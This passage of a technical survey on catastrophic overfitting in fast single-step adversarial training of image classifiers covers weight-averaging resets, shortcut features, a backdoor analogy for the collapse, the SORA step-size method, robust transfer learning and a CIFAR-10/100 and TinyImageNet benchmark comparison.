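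w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Pan concluded that the weights had drifted in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training had almost no reason to bring them back.

A 7.5% change may matter more than it seems because the training recipe uses label smoothing, which sets a target of about 64% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. The loss then can't fall below about 1.4, and guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change is around a sixth of the gap between the two. Pan also explains the drift as random movement, but accepts that it has a consistent direction in plain single-step training, so something may be pushing the weights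 towards the collapse.

Among 1,000 validation images, 16% of those that were robust at first failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that failed early had smaller logit margins before the collapse (median 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others). Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48). Margins also predict which images are fragile in robust networks that haven't collapsed, so the collapse seems to spread from images that were already close to the decision boundary.

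### Resetting to the average

If the average stays robust for longer, copying it back into the network should undo the damage. Pan's method checks robust accuracy on held-out images after each pass through the data. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in each collapse it was at least 9.6 points below after the first abnormal pass.

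The timing of the reset affects final robust accuracy. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one pass later, when the average was already damaged, and led to 7.94%.

The reset doesn't fix plain single-step training, where the averaged weights also deteriorate. Pan therefore combined it with a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four did with it, though only one of those four triggered a reset. The same run also recovered with a reset at a fixed time, which supports the idea that the averaged weights made the difference. Still, the direct evidence comes from very few runs, and Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

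A short period of stronger training can also help. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse occurred, and the network recovered several times.

### Shortcuts and triggers

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether the data could cause the collapse. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and trained networks with single-step attacks. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, training collapsed when the patterns were about as strong as the budget, but not when they were very weak, very strong or absent. After the collapse, the network used only the patterns, whereas a PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original images.

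They concluded that the collapse is a shortcut in which a network uses easy non-robust features instead of learning harder robust ones. The experiment shows that such features can trigger a collapse, though the added patterns are much simpler than anything in real photographs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that, in networks trained on ordinary images, the collapse almost completely removed features shared between classes.

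*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a secret trigger. The single-step attack used in training uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. If the network learns to use this information, the perturbation becomes a trigger for the right answer. This would explain why collapsed networks can be more accurate on single-step adversarial images than on clean ones.

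To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. At 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained with this term ended with 14.76% robust accuracy instead of 0%. However, the term may help simply by making perturbations more varied. Another of their measurements fits the analogy less well. A trigger should distinguish the classes, but perturbations for different classes overlapped more after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

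They also propose that the trigger uses a separate pathway through the network, formed by unusually large weights. Penalizing these weights prevented the collapse. One pass of ordinary training on clean images could restore stable training, but the collapse tended to return. Pan's results suggest the damage is more widespread. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

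### Adjusting the step to the curvature

The loss can also bend along the attack direction. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with single steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists steps of some sizes but not others.

Their method, SORA, chooses the step size by estimating where the loss stops rising. Let g be the gradient before a step of size α₀, p the signs of g, and g′ the gradient afterwards. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at

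α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

For example, if the slope has halved after the step, the peak is at twice that step size. Calculating g′ takes almost no extra time, because training already runs backpropagation on the perturbed image. To save computation, SORA applies the estimate to the next batch and limits the step to twice the budget. It then draws a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value.

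A drop in the cosine similarity between the same two gradients provides an early warning. In one run, the drop began about 50 batches before accuracy under single-step attacks visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD attacks. As in Pan's measurements, the loss became less linear before robustness disappeared.

SORA helped most on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Removing SORA's curvature-based step size lowered PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step sizes lowered it by only 0.2 points, although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise varied perturbations. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the step size made little difference because SORA used the maximum step almost throughout.

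### Starting from a robust network

The collapse is less likely when training starts from a network that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took an adversarially trained Swin transformer and trained it further on new datasets with plain single-step attacks. It didn't collapse at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or 8/255. Its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 points lower than with seven-step PGD training at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and training took a quarter of the time.

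The network began to overfit at 12/255 when all its weights were trained, but remained stable even at 32/255 when only the final layer was trained. This makes sense if the collapse depends on the loss becoming more curved, because the final layer alone can't change the features that the earlier layers compute. But the comparison network trained from scratch was a ResNet-50, so some of the difference in stability could come from the architecture.

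### Accuracy and cost compared

Papers on single-step methods often use different networks and training schedules, so for *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, without extra data. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results, with average AutoAttack accuracies (in percent, at 8/255) and training times. The last row comes from Pan's later study, which followed the same procedure.

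| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single step | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

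The best single-step methods now come within about half a point of multi-step training, or slightly exceed it, while taking roughly 40% to 55% as long to train. PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, because the single-step methods also used weight averaging, and against it the differences are small. Pan and Yao's claim that single-step methods can surpass PGD training mostly reflects this averaging. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes another single-step method that adapts the norm used for its step. In the same benchmark, the basic version of this method takes 1.02 times as long to train as plain single-step training, and a version with a noisy start and a consistency term reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10.

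The benchmark keeps the checkpoint from each run that performs best on held-out images, so the averages partly hide the collapse. Plain single-step training therefore scores 37.28% instead of nearly zero. Reliability also varies between datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs, is the best published single-step method on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain single-step training on the other two datasets.

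The resets never occurred in Pan's runs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the gains there came from the underlying training method, whose settings Pan adjusted for each dataset.

### What the collapse means for the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that less linear networks would be less vulnerable. Catastrophic overfitting makes the loss less linear, and the single-step attack stops working, as expected from their explanation. But PGD still succeeds within the same perturbation budget. Training can therefore remove linearity, but when it does so in this way, the network is still vulnerable and the single-step attack no longer reveals it.

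The collapse is consistent with the claim that small changes add up. In the network that Teymourian and colleagues attacked, a step of 2/255 did far more damage than one of 6/255 in the same direction, so many small changes could still combine over a short distance. After the collapse, the loss no longer rose steadily over the length of a large step, which is what makes such a step effective, but it still rose sharply close to the image. Methods such as GradAlign and local linearity regularisation keep the loss closer to linear, so that training has to reduce these increases instead of moving them to where the attack misses them.
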